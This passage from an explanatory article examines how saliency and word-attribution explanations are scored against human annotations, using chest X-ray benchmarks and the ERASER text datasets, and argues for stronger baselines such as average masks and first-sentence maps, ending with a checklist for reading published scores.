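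Empty maps can also make a score misleading. RISE, a method that covers random parts of a picture and averages the masks according to the model's output, scored 0.800 in the pointing game, the highest in that comparison. But only five of its 200 maps had any positive values, and the score comes from those five. Kuturin and colleagues sensibly don't rank RISE, which would have looked like the best method in a table that left out the number of scored pictures.

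### Chest X-rays and the average mask

Chest X-rays are a good test of these rules because patients stand in much the same position, so evidence tends to appear in similar places. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two conditions. The dataset has exact outlines for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and bounding boxes for pneumonia.

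The baseline was an average-annotation map, made from all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation sets. Two networks, U-Net and RetinaNet, trained directly on the outlines and boxes, served as an upper reference. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
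| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the condition | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over connected segments of the image, was the only method significantly better than the average mask on either condition. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and their combination were not reliably different from the average mask, and the other four methods were worse. For pneumonia, all seven other methods were worse than the mask.

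On pneumonia, XRAI reaches 87% of the trained network's score, but the average mask already reaches 78%. XRAI therefore closes only 41% of the gap between the mask and the network on pneumonia, and 31% on pneumothorax. Its lead over the mask was larger for pneumothorax (0.082) than for pneumonia (0.054), so its pneumonia score of 0.519 doesn't mean that it is better at pneumonia than at pneumothorax.

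XRAI failed Arun and colleagues' weight-randomisation test, which required the map from a random network to differ from the original at least as much as two different patients' maps differ from each other. One likely reason is that XRAI's segments come from the image, so their outlines remain when the weights are random. But training did improve XRAI's maps, which located both conditions better with trained weights than with random ones. For two methods that average over noisy copies of the X-ray, the random network's maps scored higher on pneumonia than the trained network's.

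Arun and colleagues recommend detection or segmentation networks for locating abnormalities. That is good advice, but it doesn't settle whether the saliency maps are faithful.

A map can also affect the model's output without beating a random one. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* keeps the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranks highest and records the classifier's score. A random mask scored 0.683, higher than XRAI (0.610) or Grad-CAM (0.594) but lower than a version of integrated gradients (0.735). The paper advises caution with this test, partly because XRAI and Grad-CAM produce more focused and explainable-looking maps. But a map's appearance is no reason to reject a test of its effect on the model. A better objection is that scattered random pixels preserve a rough version of the whole X-ray, so a random map made of larger patches would be a fairer baseline.

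### Chest X-rays and the radiologist benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group outlined them again to provide the human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best among the saliency methods.

In the July 2022 version of the preprint, Grad-CAM's intersection over union (IoU) was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', with an interval from 18.1% to 35.0%. In a version of the pointing game, its score was on average 29.4% lower. Results varied widely by condition. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

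Beating the benchmark doesn't mean Grad-CAM finds consolidation better than a radiologist. Like the pairwise human ceiling, the benchmark isn't the maximum possible score. Consolidation also has vague borders, so two careful radiologists may well disagree about where they lie.

The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one X-ray. Coarse maps explain part of this. If a lesion fills a quarter of one cell in Grad-CAM's grid and the map marks exactly that cell, the IoU is only 0.25. But the effect of size is hard to separate from that of position, because a large finding such as an enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, while a small lesion can be almost anywhere in the lungs. Scoring an average mask for each finding would show how much predictable positions contribute to Grad-CAM's better scores.

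Good classification did not guarantee good localisation. The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly (0.969, where guessing scores 0.5), but the map's highest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues scored only X-rays in which the model had correctly detected the finding, so that classification errors would not lower the maps' scores when the radiologists already knew the correct labels. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident, so including the X-rays the model missed would probably have lowered the average. The gap between the whole system and the radiologists is therefore likely to be larger than the published gap.

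The outlines may also include areas the classifier has no reason to mark. *MedicalPatchNet*, which proposes a chest X-ray classifier whose separate patch scores serve as its explanation, gives the example of an enlarged heart. Radiologists outline the whole heart, but saliency methods typically mark only the edges that distinguish it from a normal one. Both are reasonable, yet the map gets a low IoU. For that finding, a baseline that marks the whole heart in every X-ray could easily beat a faithful explanation.

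### Words instead of regions

The same comparisons apply to explanations of language models, where people mark words instead of regions. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support an answer.

Some of the models they tested select words outright. DeYoung and colleagues score these by word overlap:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

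where precision is the share of selected words that people marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the model selected. A second version counts whole passages, and treats a selected passage as correct if its IoU with a marked one is above 0.5.

Word-level and passage-level F1 can rank models differently. On film reviews, a model trained without human markings had a higher word-level F1 than the same design trained with them (0.322 against 0.285), but a much lower passage-level F1 (0.012 against 0.124). The model trained without markings presumably picked scattered words from the longer phrases that people had marked.

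Judging by the score of a random ordering, people marked about a quarter of the words in these reviews. Selecting the entire review would therefore give a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.25 and an F1 of about 0.40, which is higher than the F1 of any of the four models that DeYoung and colleagues tested on them. Individual annotators reached 0.80, but this is somewhat inflated because each annotator was compared with a majority vote that included their own.

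Other methods give every word a weight. The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for attention weights, gradients and LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The only baseline is random weights, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
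| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

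The random column shows that LIME beats random weights on FEVER but does worse than them on CoS-E, even though its CoS-E score is almost twice its FEVER score. On CoS-E, LIME found words that mattered to the model but were not the ones people marked. Removing the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.223 on average, compared with 0.072 for random words and 0.080 for the words attention ranked highest.

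Attention has its largest leads on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, but these may be an artefact of tied scores. If all the words in a text have the same score, and the software draws a straight line between the two ends of the precision-recall curve, the area under it is (1 + a)/2, where a is the share of words that people marked. Using the random scores as estimates of a gives 0.507 for Evidence Inference and 0.537 for BoolQ, close to the reported 0.506 and 0.525. These texts average several thousand words, so the attention weights could easily have been almost equal. Removing the words with the most attention also had about as little effect as removing random ones.

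Attention beats random weights on four of the other five datasets, but its lead on CoS-E is only 0.012. The table has no confidence intervals, so neither that lead nor the 0.009 deficit on FEVER is good evidence of a difference.

### Baselines for text

Random weights are as weak a baseline for text as for pictures, because evidence in text also tends to appear in certain positions. Writers of encyclopaedia articles and news reports usually put the main fact first, much as photographers put their subject in the middle. A map with all its weight on the first sentence is therefore the text equivalent of a centre map.

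For example, suppose each text has ten equally long sentences, one of which is the evidence, and in 40% of the texts it is the first. The first-sentence map puts 40% of its weight on the evidence on average, compared with 10% for a uniform map. An explanation that scores 30% does three times as well as the uniform map but worse than the first-sentence map. Where the pattern is less obvious, as in film reviews, where the verdict may come at the end, one can divide the texts into tenths and average how often people marked each tenth in other texts.

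For text, the counterpart of an image salience map weights words by how noticeable they are in general. A simple version gives little weight to common words such as "the" and more to rare ones. A stronger version weights each word by how often people marked it in other texts. For film reviews, it would highlight "brilliant" and "dull" without using the model. An explanation that can't beat this baseline may only be picking out emotional words, including ones that describe a character rather than the film.

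For question answering, a third baseline marks the words that also appear in the question, much as an object mask marks the objects named in a question about an image. These baselines all take little compute, and researchers need to run each one before treating a lead over random weights as agreement with human reasoning.

### A checklist for reading a published score

1. **Baselines.** Which baseline maps did the researchers score, and which was strongest on this measure? If there is only a random map, work out what a uniform map would score and ask where evidence usually lies.
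2. **Difference.** Is there an interval on the difference between the explanation and that baseline, calculated picture by picture?
3. **Units.** Did the researchers resample scenes or patients, or did they treat near-duplicates as independent?
4. **Attempts.** How many methods, heads, layers and settings did they try, and did they choose between them on separate pictures?
5. **Tuning.** Did the baselines get the same blur, resolution and choice of threshold as the explanation?
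6. **Omissions.** How many pictures does the average leave out because the model was wrong or the map was empty? Would counting them change the order?
7. **Subgroups.** Does the lead hold for small evidence as well as large, and for each class?
8. **Upper reference.** Does the human ceiling use the same kind of human map as the score, and how far does the explanation get from the baseline towards it?
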